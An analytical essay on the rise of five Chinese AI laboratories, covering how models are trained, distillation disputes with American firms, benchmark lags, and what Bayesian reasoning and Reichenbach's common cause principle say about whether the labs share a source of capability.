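# What the parallel rise of many Chinese AI laboratories shows about where their capability comes from

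## The five laboratories and the question their rise raises

A large language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to write, answer questions, reason and produce computer code. Frontier models are the most capable ones available at a given date, and near-frontier models trail them by months rather than years. For some years the most capable models came from a few American companies, mainly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. By the summer of 2026, at least five Chinese developers had near-frontier models: Alibaba with its Qwen models, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Zhipu and MiniMax.

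Nathan Lambert, an American AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, said in November 2025 that most people loosely following AI had probably not heard of any Chinese laboratory at the start of that year. He also said that some of the newer companies started working on models only after DeepSeek's success, and that many needed about six months to get near the best openly available ones (both quoted in Willison, 2025).

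Some observers take the simultaneous success of so many laboratories as proof that China has a broad ability to build these systems. Others suspect that the laboratories succeeded by copying American ones.

### The laboratories

Qwen is the model family of Alibaba Cloud, the cloud-computing arm of the e-commerce group Alibaba, and dates from April 2023. It includes models of nearly every size and kind, from small ones suited to academic experiments to Qwen3.8, which came out in 2026 and has 2.4 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). An Interconnects survey of nineteen Chinese laboratories in the summer of 2025 found that Qwen's range of models was closer to those of the big American technology companies than to those of its Chinese peers.

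DeepSeek belongs to the hedge fund High-Flyer, whose co-founder Liang Wenfeng set up the laboratory in Hangzhou in July 2023. Its R1 model, which works through problems step by step before answering, made headlines around the world in January 2025. DeepSeek released its V4 models in April 2026.

Yang Zhilin, Zhou Xinyu and Wu Yuxin founded Moonshot AI in March 2023. The private Beijing company has about 300 employees and calls its models Kimi. Kimi K3, from July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, more than any earlier model that outsiders could download.

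Zhipu, which now uses the name Z.ai abroad, is the oldest of the specialist companies. It grew out of Tsinghua University in Beijing in 2019, and its GLM (General Language Model) series goes back to 2021, before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Its shares began trading in Hong Kong on 8 January 2026. Linklaters (2026), the law firm that advised on the sale, put the proceeds at about HK$4.35 billion and described the listing as the world's first stock-market listing of a large-model developer.

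MiniMax, a Shanghai company founded in December 2021, listed in Hong Kong one day after Zhipu. It is better known for consumer products, such as the companion app Talkie and the video generator Hailuo, than for its language models. The latest model in its main text line, MiniMax-M3, came out in June 2026.

China has other AI laboratories besides these five. The phone maker Xiaomi develops the MiMo models, TikTok's owner ByteDance has a research arm named Seed, and Tencent, which owns the messaging service WeChat, develops the Hunyuan models. The Chinese press and investors count the start-up StepFun among six "AI tigers", along with Zhipu, Moonshot, MiniMax, Baichuan and 01.AI.

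### How a language model is made

A language model is a very large mathematical function. It takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a probability for every token that might come next. Its parameters determine what it computes, and their values are more or less random before training. Engineers usually call the learned values weights.

Pre-training turns the model's weights into something useful, and it is usually the largest stage of training. The developer runs an enormous quantity of text through the model (15.5 trillion tokens for Moonshot's 2025 model Kimi K2) and has it predict each next token in turn. If the model gave the correct token a probability p, its penalty is −log p. The penalty is 0 when p is 1, about 0.7 when p is 0.5, and about 4.6 when p is 0.01. The training program works out, for every weight, which way a small change would lower the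 average penalty, makes the change, and moves on to the next batch of text. The model learns grammar, facts and some reasoning without being taught them explicitly, because they help it predict the next token. The result is a base model, which can continue almost any text plausibly but does not yet behave like an assistant.

Discussions of the Chinese models often mention two design features, attention and mixture of experts. Attention relates each token to the earlier ones, for instance a pronoun to the name it stands for. The computation required by standard attention grows with the square of the text's length, so a laboratory that wants its model to process whole books or large programs has good reason to redesign it. Mixture of experts divides much of the model into many sub-networks, the "experts", and a small routing component picks a few of them for each token. Without this division,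 a model with trillions of parameters would be very slow and expensive to run, because every token would have to pass through all of them. Kimi K2 has a trillion parameters but uses only 32 billion, about 3 per cent, for any one token.

Post-training comes next and has two parts. One is much like pre-training on a small scale. The developer shows the model good examples of questions and answers, and the model learns to produce text like them. The other is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times and the training program adjusts it towards the attempts that scored well. For a programming task, the score can simply be whether the repaired program passes its tests. Where no such check exists, another model can grade the attempts. The task, the software in which the model acts and the means of scoring together make up an environment. A laboratory that trains this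 way needs a great many environments and the computing power to run them.

Zhipu's GLM-5.3, released in August 2026, shows the effect of post-training in isolation because it uses exactly the same base model as its predecessor, GLM-5.2. According to Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*, Zhipu attributed the improvement to more environments, more diverse tasks and more computing power used on them. Lambert thinks Zhipu is particularly strong in post-training and Moonshot in pre-training. A laboratory can be strong at one stage and ordinary at the other, so it makes sense to ask separately where its capability at each stage comes from.

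The finished model is one or more files of weights. OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their leading models to themselves and sell access, so customers send text over the internet and get text back. The five Chinese laboratories have mostly released open-weight models instead, whose weights anyone may download, run and alter. Zhipu attaches almost no licence conditions, while Moonshot asks the larger companies that sell access to Kimi K3 for a share of their revenue. A developer can publish a model's weights and still keep back the training data and most of the training code, so open weights do not fully show how a model was made.

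Open weights make it harder to count laboratories, because a company can take another company's base model and do only the post-training, at a small fraction of the cost. Interconnects noted that Skywork, a Singaporean firm in the survey of nineteen laboratories, had stopped pre-training its own models and begun building on other companies' models. One of Skywork's reasoning models started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B.

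That name describes a case of distillation, which means training one model, the student, on the answers of another, the teacher. Here the teacher was DeepSeek's R1 and the student was a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters. DeepSeek had R1 write out solutions to many problems, then trained the Qwen model to produce the same kind of text. DeepSeek did nothing underhand, and the practice is common. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes it as a legitimate method that frontier laboratories routinely use to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models.

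A teacher model can supply answers for the student to imitate. It can also write the tasks that the student practises on in reinforcement learning and grade the student's attempts against a list of criteria, and Anthropic mentions both of these uses. Answers that include the teacher's intermediate reasoning are especially valuable because the student can learn the method as well as the result. This gives companies that sell access to their models a motive to hide that reasoning or show only a summary.

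### Three things people call theft

In the debate about Chinese AI, people often use the word "theft" for any of three acts, which differ in method and in what the taker gets.

Copying the weights is plain theft. Someone breaks into a company's computers, or uses an employee's existing access, and takes the files. At one byte per parameter, a trillion-parameter model takes up about a terabyte, which fits on a cheap portable drive. Whoever holds the files has the entire model, including the results of all its pre-training, and can run it the same week or train it further. But the files don't include an explanation of how to build the next model.

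Taking trade secrets means taking all or part of that explanation, such as training code, the composition of the training data, or records of which experiments failed. The taker still has to find the chips, data and engineers and carry out the training, but can skip many of the mistakes. When an engineer changes employers, she legitimately takes much of her skill with her, and it can be hard to say where that skill ends and her former employer's property begins.

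Unauthorised distillation requires no break-in. The user opens an account, sends questions and keeps the answers, and the offence is training a model on them when the company's terms forbid it. OpenAI's services agreement, for example, generally bars customers from using its outputs to develop competing models. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* notes that recent allegations mainly concern breaches of such agreements, and that no court has found that the alleged conduct took place. The distiller gets a sample of the model's behaviour but none of its weights, and needs a capable base model of its own to train on that sample.

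The American and Chinese governments disagree about whether unauthorised distillation is theft. Distillation itself is not illegal, according to *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a Reuters investigation carried by The Straits Times. At meetings in Chengdu in July 2026, American officials warned Chinese regulators that some of what developers were doing could amount to intellectual property theft. The Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique and said it was open to acting where real theft occurred, but made no concrete promises. As of June, American export controls, which restrict the sale of advanced chips to China, did not cover unauthorised distillation at scale, according to Osmonbekov (2026) in *Anthropic's Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO*.

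### Four explanations

If one laboratory catches up, luck or stolen help could explain it. When five or more do so within a couple of years, both explanations begin to look less likely, and general competence more likely. This inference depends on the laboratories having succeeded separately. If they all drew on the same source, five successes may tell us little more than one would. There are four main possible explanations for the rise.

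*Broad capacity* is the explanation that many Chinese laboratories each have the engineers, data and enough chips to build such models, and would have reached roughly this level without taking anything improperly from an American company.

Under the *few beneficiaries* explanation, one or a few laboratories advanced through espionage, using stolen weights or trade secrets. A large number of successful laboratories seems to count against this explanation more directly than against the others, since a thief has no obvious reason to share with competitors.

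*Shared extraction* is the hypothesis that many laboratories advanced by distilling the same American models. They would not need to coordinate, because anyone who can get an account can query those models. The success of many laboratories is therefore much less surprising under this hypothesis than under espionage.

The remaining possibility is *open diffusion*, in which many laboratories advanced by using the same published designs, code and weights. DeepSeek and others have published a good deal of their work. A company that builds on it does nothing wrong, but its success is weaker evidence of its ability to invent than a model built wholly on its own ideas would be.

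All four explanations can be partly true of the same model. For example, a laboratory could take a published mixture-of-experts design, make its own improvements to the attention mechanism, pre-train on its own chips and then post-train partly on answers from Anthropic's model Claude. Three of the four explanations would then apply, each to a different part of the work. The mixture could also vary between companies. Some help fits none of the four neatly, such as a shared source that laboratories buy in the ordinary way. Lambert reports, with much uncertainty, that American data companies have begun selling reinforcement-learning environments to Chinese laboratories, possibly including many that American laboratories also use.

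Anthropic is the most prominent proponent of the view that extraction matters a great deal. In February 2026 it accused three of the laboratories of distilling Claude without permission and wrote that their advances depend "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. Anthropic argues that people misread rapid Chinese progress when they take it as a sign that innovation can get round the chip controls, and that the controls are worth keeping because large-scale extraction itself requires advanced chips. Anthropic sells Claude and has supported the controls throughout, so its claim should be checked against evidence from elsewhere, though not dismissed.

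Lambert takes the opposite view. In his article on GLM-5.3, he writes that the laboratories' ability to keep pace is "really not a distillation story". He thinks the simplest explanation is that Zhipu is very good at what it does. He accepts that Chinese laboratories could use American reasoning traces at scale, but denies that distillation is the major factor. The disagreement does not divide strictly by country or company. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, has said that Kimi K3 is too good for distillation to explain its performance, according to Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next*.

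Anthropic and Lambert disagree less than their headlines suggest. Anthropic's February statement concerned DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, while Lambert was writing mainly about Zhipu. Neither has given a figure, and "in significant part" is compatible with "not the major factor" if the part is, say, a quarter.

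## How close to the frontier, and how many developers

How much there is to explain depends on how close the Chinese models are to the frontier. One of the most widely quoted measures is the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that runs the same tests on new models. The index is a weighted average of nine tests on a scale from 0 to 100. Office work, programming, science and general knowledge each make up a quarter of the weight. In one office test, the model gets the spreadsheets, emails and interview transcripts from a business project that lasts several weeks, and has to produce finished documents from them. In one programming test, it has to change real open-source software.

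Artificial Analysis replaces the tests in its index when they become too easy, and the index went through nine versions, major and minor, between January and November 2026. A model's score can change by several points between versions even though the model hasn't changed, so scores are only comparable within one version. The scores below are all from version 5.0, which came out on 28 October 2026. The American models' scores come from a comparison by Google DeepMind, and the Chinese models' scores come from IT之家's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology news site.

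| Developer | Model | Score (version 5.0) |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemini 4 Carbon | 59 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 | 58 |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 57 |
| Moonshot | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 46 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 32 |
| Zhipu | GLM-5.3 | 32 |
| Alibaba, MiniMax | Models with published weights | 32 or less |

The last row follows from IT之家's remark that 32 was the highest score of any model whose weights were already public. Moonshot had promised to publish the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro by 4 November. Moonshot is 13 points behind Google. DeepSeek and Zhipu are 27 points behind, below even Anthropic's small model Claude Haiku 5.5, which scored 36.

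The top scores come from the most expensive settings. Users of most leading models can choose how much the model reasons before it answers. IT之家 reports that Claude Opus 5.5 gains 23 points between its lowest and highest settings, while the cost per task rises from $0.98 to $10.04. At the lowest setting it would score about 35, below Kimi K3.1 Pro's 46. GPT-6 Astra's 57 costs $6.24 per task, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra*. Moonshot's models have tended to be cheaper. In July, Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026) put Kimi K3 at $0.94 per task and Claude Fable 5, the leader at the time, at $2.75. Part of the gap at the top therefore probably reflects how much computing the customer pays for, though no Chinese developer's model in the table scores 58 at any price.

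Rankings also change quickly. Writing in Interconnects in July 2026, Lambert ranked the developers by their best models and placed Moonshot third, Zhipu fifth, Google seventh and Alibaba eighth. By November Google had the top score in the table, and Artificial Analysis reported a further small gain for Google's next model, Gemini 4 Neon. A laboratory can fall behind for a few months and come back, so a poor score on one date is weak evidence about what it can build.

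### The lag in months

A lag in months is easier to interpret than a difference in points. The lag usually means the time since the leaders reached the follower's current level. It can also mean the time the follower will need to reach the leaders' current level, but estimating that requires a forecast.

The pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, estimated both after Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. To measure the backward-looking lag, scaling01 found the American models that score just below and just above Kimi K3 and counted the time since their release. The estimate was 1.2 to 1.6 months on the Artificial Analysis index (version 4.1) and 4.4 to 5.3 months on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

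The model and the date are the same, so the difference must come from the indexes. The research institute Epoch AI builds its index with a method from exam design called item response theory. The method gives each AI model a capability C, and each test a difficulty D and a slope a, and assumes that the model's expected score on the test is

1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals the test's difficulty should score 50 per cent. A program then searches for the values of C, D and a that best fit all the known scores. Tests that nearly every model passes, or nearly every model fails, have little influence on the ranking, because the curve is almost flat near 0 and 100 per cent.

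Artificial Analysis chooses its weights by hand instead. Version 4.1 gave 58 per cent of the weight to programming and agentic tasks, which are long jobs that a model does on its own with software tools. Kimi K3 was very good at both. It was much weaker at FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems that counts towards Epoch's index but not Artificial Analysis's, and did worse there than GPT-5.2 Pro, which was already seven months old. scaling01 regards the Artificial Analysis index as a measure of everyday usefulness and Epoch's as the better guide to general ability, which seems fair.

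The Epoch figure is uncertain because it comes from scaling01's own preliminary calculation, based on the first test results. That calculation gave Kimi K3 a capability score of 155.5, with a 90 per cent interval from 153.9 to 158.2. In Epoch AI's table, GPT-5.2 Pro (December 2025) has 154.7 and GPT-5.4 Pro (March 2026) has 157.9, so the interval covers lags from about four months to seven or more. Epoch gave Moonshot's previous model, Kimi K2.7 Code, a score of 150.1 in June, which put it more than six months behind.

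Lambert estimated in Interconnects that Kimi K3 had cut the gap to the frontier from a much-debated six to nine months to perhaps three to five. Around five months is a reasonable figure for the best Chinese model in July 2026, and other Chinese models were further behind.

The two indexes differ even more when projected forward. When scaling01 fitted trend lines to each country's best models, the Chinese line overtook the American one in late 2027 on the Artificial Analysis index but never on Epoch's. scaling01 also forecast when Chinese models would match Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave to selected organisations in April 2026. The national trend gave a date of March 2027, eleven months after Mythos Preview came out. The separate trends for Moonshot and Zhipu gave late December 2026, a lag of eight to nine months, with a plausible range of about six and a half to twelve and a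 half months. The forward-looking lag is longer than the backward-looking one because the American frontier, especially Anthropic's models, had been improving faster on this measure.

### The revision of October 2026

Chinese laboratories lost ground in version 5.0 of the Artificial Analysis index. Kimi K3.1 Pro reportedly fell from 55 to 46 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash from 45 to 32. According to IT之家, the gap between the leader and the best open-weight model grew from 3 points to 12, if Kimi K3.1 Pro counts as open. The top American score stayed about the same, since the 3-point gap puts the old leader at about 58, and Claude Opus 5.5 leads IT之家's list on the new version with 58.

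Some American models have done worse. Claude Fable 5 led the index with 60 in July, and its successor, Fable 5.1, has 49 on version 5.0, although the index was revised several times between those scores. An earlier revision also lowered scores for models from both countries. On 7 June, MEO Advisors' *AA Intelligence Index* (2026) listed Claude Opus 4.8 at 61.4, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview at 57.2 and Alibaba's Qwen3.7 Max at 56.6. Later that month Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced version 4.1, with harder tasks and more weight on agentic ones, and Opus 4.8 fell to 56. The Google and Alibaba models must both have dropped below 51, because Artificial Analysis wrote in July that until June only Anthropic and OpenAI had reached that score. Harder tests seem to lower the scores of models behind the leader more than the leader's own, whichever country they come from.

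IT之家 attributes the October drop to the new version removing points that developers had gained by optimising for public question sets. If a test's questions are on the internet, a model may have been trained on them and may simply reproduce the answers. Private questions prevent this. Artificial Analysis (2026) had said in September that it was adding private tests "to prevent gaming", and in version 5.0 tests with private questions or hidden answers carry 60 per cent of the weight.

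This explanation is only partly convincing. Artificial Analysis' *AI Model Evaluations* marks four of the tests in the index as private: AA-Briefcase (office work), AutomationBench-AA (routine work across business software), FrontierCode 2.0 (programming) and AA-Omniscience (factual knowledge). Together they account for half the weight, and CritPt, a physics test graded by its official server, accounts for another tenth. But all of these except FrontierCode were in the previous version in some form, with 45 per cent of the weight. The share of private material therefore rose from 45 to 60 per cent, less than the headline suggests.

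Kimi K3.1 Pro's largest deficits also do not fit this explanation, because they are on tests that Artificial Analysis does not mark as private. IT之家 singles out HLE-Diamond, a set of 1,000 difficult academic questions, and Terminal-Bench-Science, in which the model carries out research tasks on a computer. Kimi K3.1 Pro scores 37 per cent on HLE-Diamond, against 68 for Claude Opus 5.5. The test has a weight of 10 per cent, so it accounts for about 3 of the 12 points between the two models' overall scores. On Terminal-Bench-Science, Kimi K3.1 Pro scores 34 per cent, against 63 for GPT-6 Astra. That test has a weight of 15 per cent, so it accounts for more than 4 of the 11 points between those two models.

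The Chinese models have sometimes done rather well on private tests. FrontierCode 2.0 tests whether a software project's maintainers would accept a model's change, and a single serious fault scores zero. Claude Opus 5.5 came first, but DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 28 per cent, ahead of Google's Gemini 4 Argon (25.7), Kimi K3.1 Pro (25.5) and OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna (25.2). In July, Kimi K3 came second on AA-Briefcase, behind Claude Fable 5 and ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol. A laboratory whose scores came mainly from leaked questions should not do this well on private tests.

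A better explanation for much of the drop is that version 5.0 contains more research science and specialist knowledge, where Chinese models were already weaker. Kimi K3's poor FrontierMath result had also suggested this weakness three months earlier.

### Training for the tests

A developer can raise its scores without ever seeing a test question. If a well-known test asks models to repair software from a command line, the developer can build or buy thousands of similar exercises and use them for reinforcement learning. The model gets better at that kind of repair but may improve much less at related work. Keeping the questions private doesn't prevent this, because developers still know what type of task the test contains. New tests offer some protection because nobody has had time to prepare for them. The large gap on Terminal-Bench-Science, which was new to the index in October, could therefore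 partly result from training aimed at the older tests.

People in the industry call the extreme form "benchmaxxing", which means concentrating on the tests until the scores no longer reflect how well the model works in practice. Lambert wrote in Interconnects that a subtle version is standard practice at a remarkable number of laboratories, and that many companies buy training data for the tests where they are behind. He thought Zhipu probably cared slightly more about public tests than OpenAI or Anthropic, because its rank on the Artificial Analysis index directly affects its share price. Even so, he considered GLM-5.3's scores genuine. He thought the model was competitive partly because it was narrower than its American rivals, since it could not process images and had fewer kinds of customer to satisfy. Its 32 points on the broader version 5.0 fit that judgement fairly well.

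Developers can also choose which tests to publish. Moonshot reported 35 results for Kimi K3, which beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. scaling01 pointed out that 24 of the 35 concerned vision or agentic tasks, while none covered cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, and there were no serious ones on mathematics. The results support little more than the claim that Kimi K3 was about as good at programming as the American leaders.

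A very small model gives the clearest sign that narrow training could raise scores on the summer's index. The programmer Willison (2026), in *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*, noted in August that this Alibaba model, with 27 billion parameters, was only one point behind GLM-5.2, with 753 billion, and DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1.7 trillion. He called it "truly astonishing". Because its weights are public, it can have at most 32 points on version 5.0, so it lost at least 20. GLM-5.2 must also have lost at least 20. Kimi K3.1 Pro, a far larger model than Qwen, reportedly lost 9 points in the October revision, though the Qwen figure also includes several smaller revisions in September.

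### Release dates

Every lag given so far is measured between public releases, which understates the lag of a company that releases its models sooner after finishing them. Suppose an American company finishes a model in January, tests it for three months and releases it in April. A Chinese company finishes an equally good model in May and releases it the same week. The releases are one month apart, but the Chinese company reached that level of capability four months later.

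In Interconnects, Lambert estimated that Zhipu takes days to release a finished model, while OpenAI and Anthropic take months. He thinks this difference is probably the largest single reason why Chinese laboratories appear to keep up. They can spend the time saved on further training, and he considers it very likely that the American companies have far better models in internal use than Zhipu or Moonshot do. Zhipu did delay GLM-5.3, though, letting selected security partners examine it first and holding back its weights for about two weeks after the announcement.

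Anthropic's Mythos Preview gives some idea of the size of the effect. According to scaling01, Anthropic's employees had access to it from 24 February 2026, though possibly not in its final form, and selected organisations got it on 7 April. The public got Claude Fable 5, which scaling01 believes is a smaller model distilled from Mythos, on 9 June, fifteen weeks after employees first had access to Mythos. Kimi K3 came out only five weeks after Fable 5, but that was twenty weeks after Anthropic's staff started using Mythos, and K3 was still not as good as Mythos.

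In July scaling01 also predicted that nobody would be talking about China catching up once Anthropic and OpenAI released Fable 5.1 and GPT-6. This was half right, since on version 5.0, GPT-6 Astra is 11 points ahead of Kimi K3.1 Pro but Fable 5.1 is only 3 points ahead.

The public gap is what matters to customers, but the internal gap is more relevant to what the Chinese laboratories can build, and it is probably one to three months wider. Safety testing alone would add about a month, according to scaling01.

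### How many developers

The number of Chinese developers near the frontier depends heavily on which version of the index is used. The table applies a strict threshold (fewer than 5 points behind the leader) and a lenient one (fewer than 10) to three versions. For version 4.0, it combines the MEO Advisors list with the score of 54 that Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) gave Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 in April.

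| Version | Leader | Fewer than 5 points behind | Fewer than 10 points behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0, June 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 (61) | Alibaba | Alibaba, MiniMax, Moonshot, Xiaomi, DeepSeek |
| 4.1, July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 (60) | Moonshot | Moonshot, Zhipu |
| 5.0, autumn 2026 | Gemini 4 Carbon (59) | None | None |

The count falls from five to none in about five months because the tests became harder and the leaders released new models, not because the laboratories got worse. Ten points also mean something different on each version, so a threshold in months is more useful. If the threshold is half a year, only Moonshot clearly qualifies, with a lag of around five months in July. If it is a year, Zhipu probably qualifies as well, given scaling01's forecast, and so does DeepSeek, which has the same score as Zhipu on version 5.0. Alibaba and MiniMax very likely qualify too, though the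 case for MiniMax rests mostly on a single list from June. All five trail the leaders by months rather than years, and none has caught up.

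## How much several successes prove when they may share a cause

Five Chinese laboratories within about a year of the frontier look like five pieces of evidence that China has a repeatable system for producing strong models. Poe Zhao, a technology analyst in Beijing, said in August 2026 that recent releases suggested such a system, after Chinese developers had released five strong models in eight weeks. Chinese progress "no longer looks like a single-company breakthrough", he said in the Los Angeles Times' *China's AI blitz puts OpenAI and Anthropic in a 'death zone'* (2026).

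Probability theory offers a way to work out how much the five successes prove, by comparing how likely they would be under each of the four explanations.

### Five independent successes

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable an observation is under one explanation than under another. Bayes' rule uses it to update a belief:

odds after the observation = odds before the observation × likelihood ratio

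Odds of 1 to 1 correspond to a probability of 50 per cent, and odds of 3 to 1 to 75 per cent.

Suppose, using invented numbers for illustration, that each of five laboratories has a 0.6 chance of reaching near-frontier level under broad capacity and a 0.2 chance under few beneficiaries. A 0.2 chance means one success in five on average, roughly what one would expect if a single laboratory had stolen help and the rest struggled. One success then favours broad capacity by 0.6 to 0.2, or 3 to 1. If the successes are independent, the ratios multiply, and five successes favour broad capacity by 3^5, or 243 to 1. Someone who began at even odds should then be 99.6 per cent sure of broad capacity.

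The result depends somewhat on the details of the theft. If the thief is certain to succeed and each of the other four laboratories has a 0.2 chance of success, the ratio is about 49 to 1, which is still strong evidence.

Multiplying the ratios is correct only if, under each explanation, one laboratory's success doesn't change the probability of another's. Otherwise, we have to estimate the probability of all the successes together under each explanation. *Relative plausibility versus probabilism* (2026), a paper on legal proof, gives the example of two independent eyewitnesses who tell the same unusual story. Two liars would be very unlikely to invent the same story separately, so the two testimonies together can be stronger evidence than the sum of their separate contributions. But if the witnesses had agreed on the story beforehand, the second testimony would add almost nothing.

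### Adding a shared route

Now suppose that, with probability c, there is a shared route that gives every laboratory a 0.8 chance of success, whichever of the two explanations is true. The route could be a published design or an American model that anyone can query. The probability that all n laboratories succeed becomes

c × 0.8^n + (1 − c) × p^n

where p is 0.6 under broad capacity and 0.2 under few beneficiaries. For five laboratories and c = 0.1, this gives 0.103 under broad capacity and 0.033 under few beneficiaries. The ratio is about 3.1 to 1, where it was 243 to 1 without the route. At c = 0.5 it is about 1.2 to 1, which is hardly evidence at all. Someone who began at even odds would end at 76 per cent in the first case and 55 per cent in the second.

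| Probability of a shared route (c) | 1 success | 3 successes | 5 successes | 10 successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 27 | 243 | 59,049 |
| 0.01 | 2.9 | 16.8 | 22.3 | 6.6 |
| 0.1 | 2.4 | 4.2 | 3.1 | 1.5 |
| 0.5 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.1 |

The ratio falls so far because five successes have only about a 3 in 10,000 chance of occurring without either broad capacity or a shared route. If all five laboratories succeeded in a country without broad capacity, they almost certainly shared a route (99 per cent, for c = 0.1). With a shared route, five successes are about equally likely whether or not the laboratories were also capable.

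The calculation shows that five successes can rule out a single secret thief as the explanation without establishing broad capacity. If a route was open to everyone, the right explanation is shared extraction or open diffusion, perhaps with some theft as well.

In the third row of the table, the ratio peaks at three successes and then falls, so ten successes are weaker evidence for broad capacity than one. *Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) analyses this effect with a formula of the same kind. In one example, a Roman pot dug up in Britain was made either there or in Italy. A laboratory test for British clay is wrong 30 per cent of the time, so it is worth repeating. But 1 per cent of pots come from workshops that added the element that the test detects, and these pots test positive 90 per cent of the time wherever they were made. Confidence that the pot is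 British peaks after five positive results. After that, each further positive makes it more likely that the pot came from one of these workshops, and the probability of British origin falls back towards 50 per cent.

Gunn and colleagues also applied the formula to police line-ups. If one line-up in ten thousand is biased so that nearly every witness picks the suspect, ten unanimous witnesses are weaker evidence of guilt than three. They connect this result with a rule of ancient Jewish law, under which a court acquitted a defendant whom all its judges had found guilty.

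In the laboratory example, the ratio falls because the route gives a better chance of success (0.8) than broad capacity does (0.6). If both gave 0.6, the ratio for c = 0.1 would rise towards a limit of 10 to 1, reaching 9.6 to 1 with five laboratories, still far below 243 to 1. The result would also change if the route were more likely under one explanation than under the other. For example, laboratories that cannot build models unaided have more reason to look for a shortcut. If c were 0.1 under broad capacity and 0.3 under few beneficiaries, five successes would favour neither explanation.

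### Explanations that predict the same thing

The most important comparison in the dispute over Chinese AI is between broad capacity, shared extraction and open diffusion. Suppose that each laboratory has a 0.6 chance of success under any of these three explanations and, as before, a 0.2 chance under few beneficiaries, and that each of the four explanations starts at 25 per cent. After five independent successes, few beneficiaries falls to about 0.1 per cent and the other three rise to 33.3 per cent each. Adding more successful laboratories would never separate those three, because each new success is equally likely under all of them.

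The successes could even count against broad capacity. If a laboratory has a 0.8 chance of succeeding by querying American models and a 0.6 chance through its own capacity, five successes favour shared extraction by (0.8/0.6)^5, or about 4 to 1. Nobody knows the true probabilities well enough to rely on that figure. But anyone who infers broad capacity from the number of successful laboratories is assuming that extraction would have worked less well than the laboratories' own skill, and that assumption needs its own evidence.

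So Zhao was right that the releases no longer looked like the work of one exceptional company. To find out where the "repeatable system" comes from, we need observations that the three explanations predict differently, such as whether the models contain the same published components or what happens to the laboratories when American companies block their access.

### Reichenbach's common cause principle

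The best-known version of the shared-cause idea is in the philosopher Hans Reichenbach's *The Direction of Time*, published posthumously in 1956. Hofer-Szabó's *The Common Cause Principle* quotes his short version: "If an improbable coincidence has occurred, there must exist a common cause". If both lamps in a room go out at once, Reichenbach says, we look for a blown fuse, because two bulbs are unlikely to burn out together by chance.

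The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle* (2020) gives the exact version. Suppose that events A and B happen together more often than chance would predict, and that neither causes the other. There is then an earlier event C that makes both of them more probable. Once one knows whether C occurred, A and B are independent:

P(A and B | C) = P(A | C) × P(B | C)

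The same holds when C is absent. In Reichenbach's term, C "screens off" A from B. The shared route does this in the laboratory example. If we know the route exists, each laboratory has a 0.8 chance of success, whatever happened to the others.

In Reichenbach's numerical example, the two leading actors in a theatre company usually eat at the same restaurant. The food has a 0.1 probability of being tainted. Each actor falls ill with probability 0.8 if it is tainted and 0.1 if it isn't. Both are ill on 7.3 per cent of nights, whereas independent illnesses would coincide on only 2.9 per cent. When both are ill, the probability that the food was tainted is about 88 per cent. The actors could still have fallen ill separately, so the principle doesn't prove that a common cause was responsible on any particular occasion.

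The principle is of limited use here because it concerns correlations, and the rise of the Chinese laboratories has happened only once. The Encyclopedia gives a comparable case. The British and the Japanese both fry seafood in batter, and the technique seems to have reached both from the Moors of medieval Iberia. It is reasonable to call that a common origin, but there is no probabilistic correlation to which the principle could apply. Historians know about the origin because they can trace the recipe to Britain through Sephardic Jews and to Japan through Portuguese traders. Similarly, tracing particular designs, data and people will show more about whether the laboratories' successes share a cause than the fact that they rose together.

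Reichenbach's principle also covers the possibility that one event caused the other. This very likely happened in China, where some companies began working on models only after DeepSeek's success. Two events can also have more than one common cause, in which case accounting for one cause does not make the events independent, because the other still connects them. So even someone who has accounted for everything the laboratories took from published designs would still have to ask whether distillation was another common cause.

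If several laboratories depend on the same source, they should also run into trouble together when they lose it. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* reported signs of this in late 2026. Zhipu had allegedly delayed releases after the United States made it harder to rent advanced chips in other Asian countries. DeepSeek was reportedly having trouble because American companies now hid more of their models' reasoning. However, two laboratories with different shortages are weak evidence of a common source, and the same article says that DeepSeek was moving to Chinese chips made by Huawei. It would be much stronger evidence if several laboratories slowed down within weeks of losing the same supply.

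### Galton's problem

Anthropologists met the same difficulty in the nineteenth century. Edward Tylor collected information on marriage and descent in about 350 societies and presented his findings to the Anthropological Institute in London. *On a Method of Investigating the Development of Institutions* (1889) argued that anthropology needed stricter methods of this kind. Tylor's tables seemed to show that institutions shift from the mother's line to the father's as societies become more complex.

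The statistician Francis Galton, who was in the audience, asked how many of the societies were really separate cases. Some had inherited their customs from a common ancestor, and others had borrowed them from neighbours. *Parasites and politics* reports his argument that customs from a common source are duplicate copies of one original. If ten societies took a custom from an eleventh, they show that the custom spread, but they don't provide ten separate pieces of evidence that complexity produces it.

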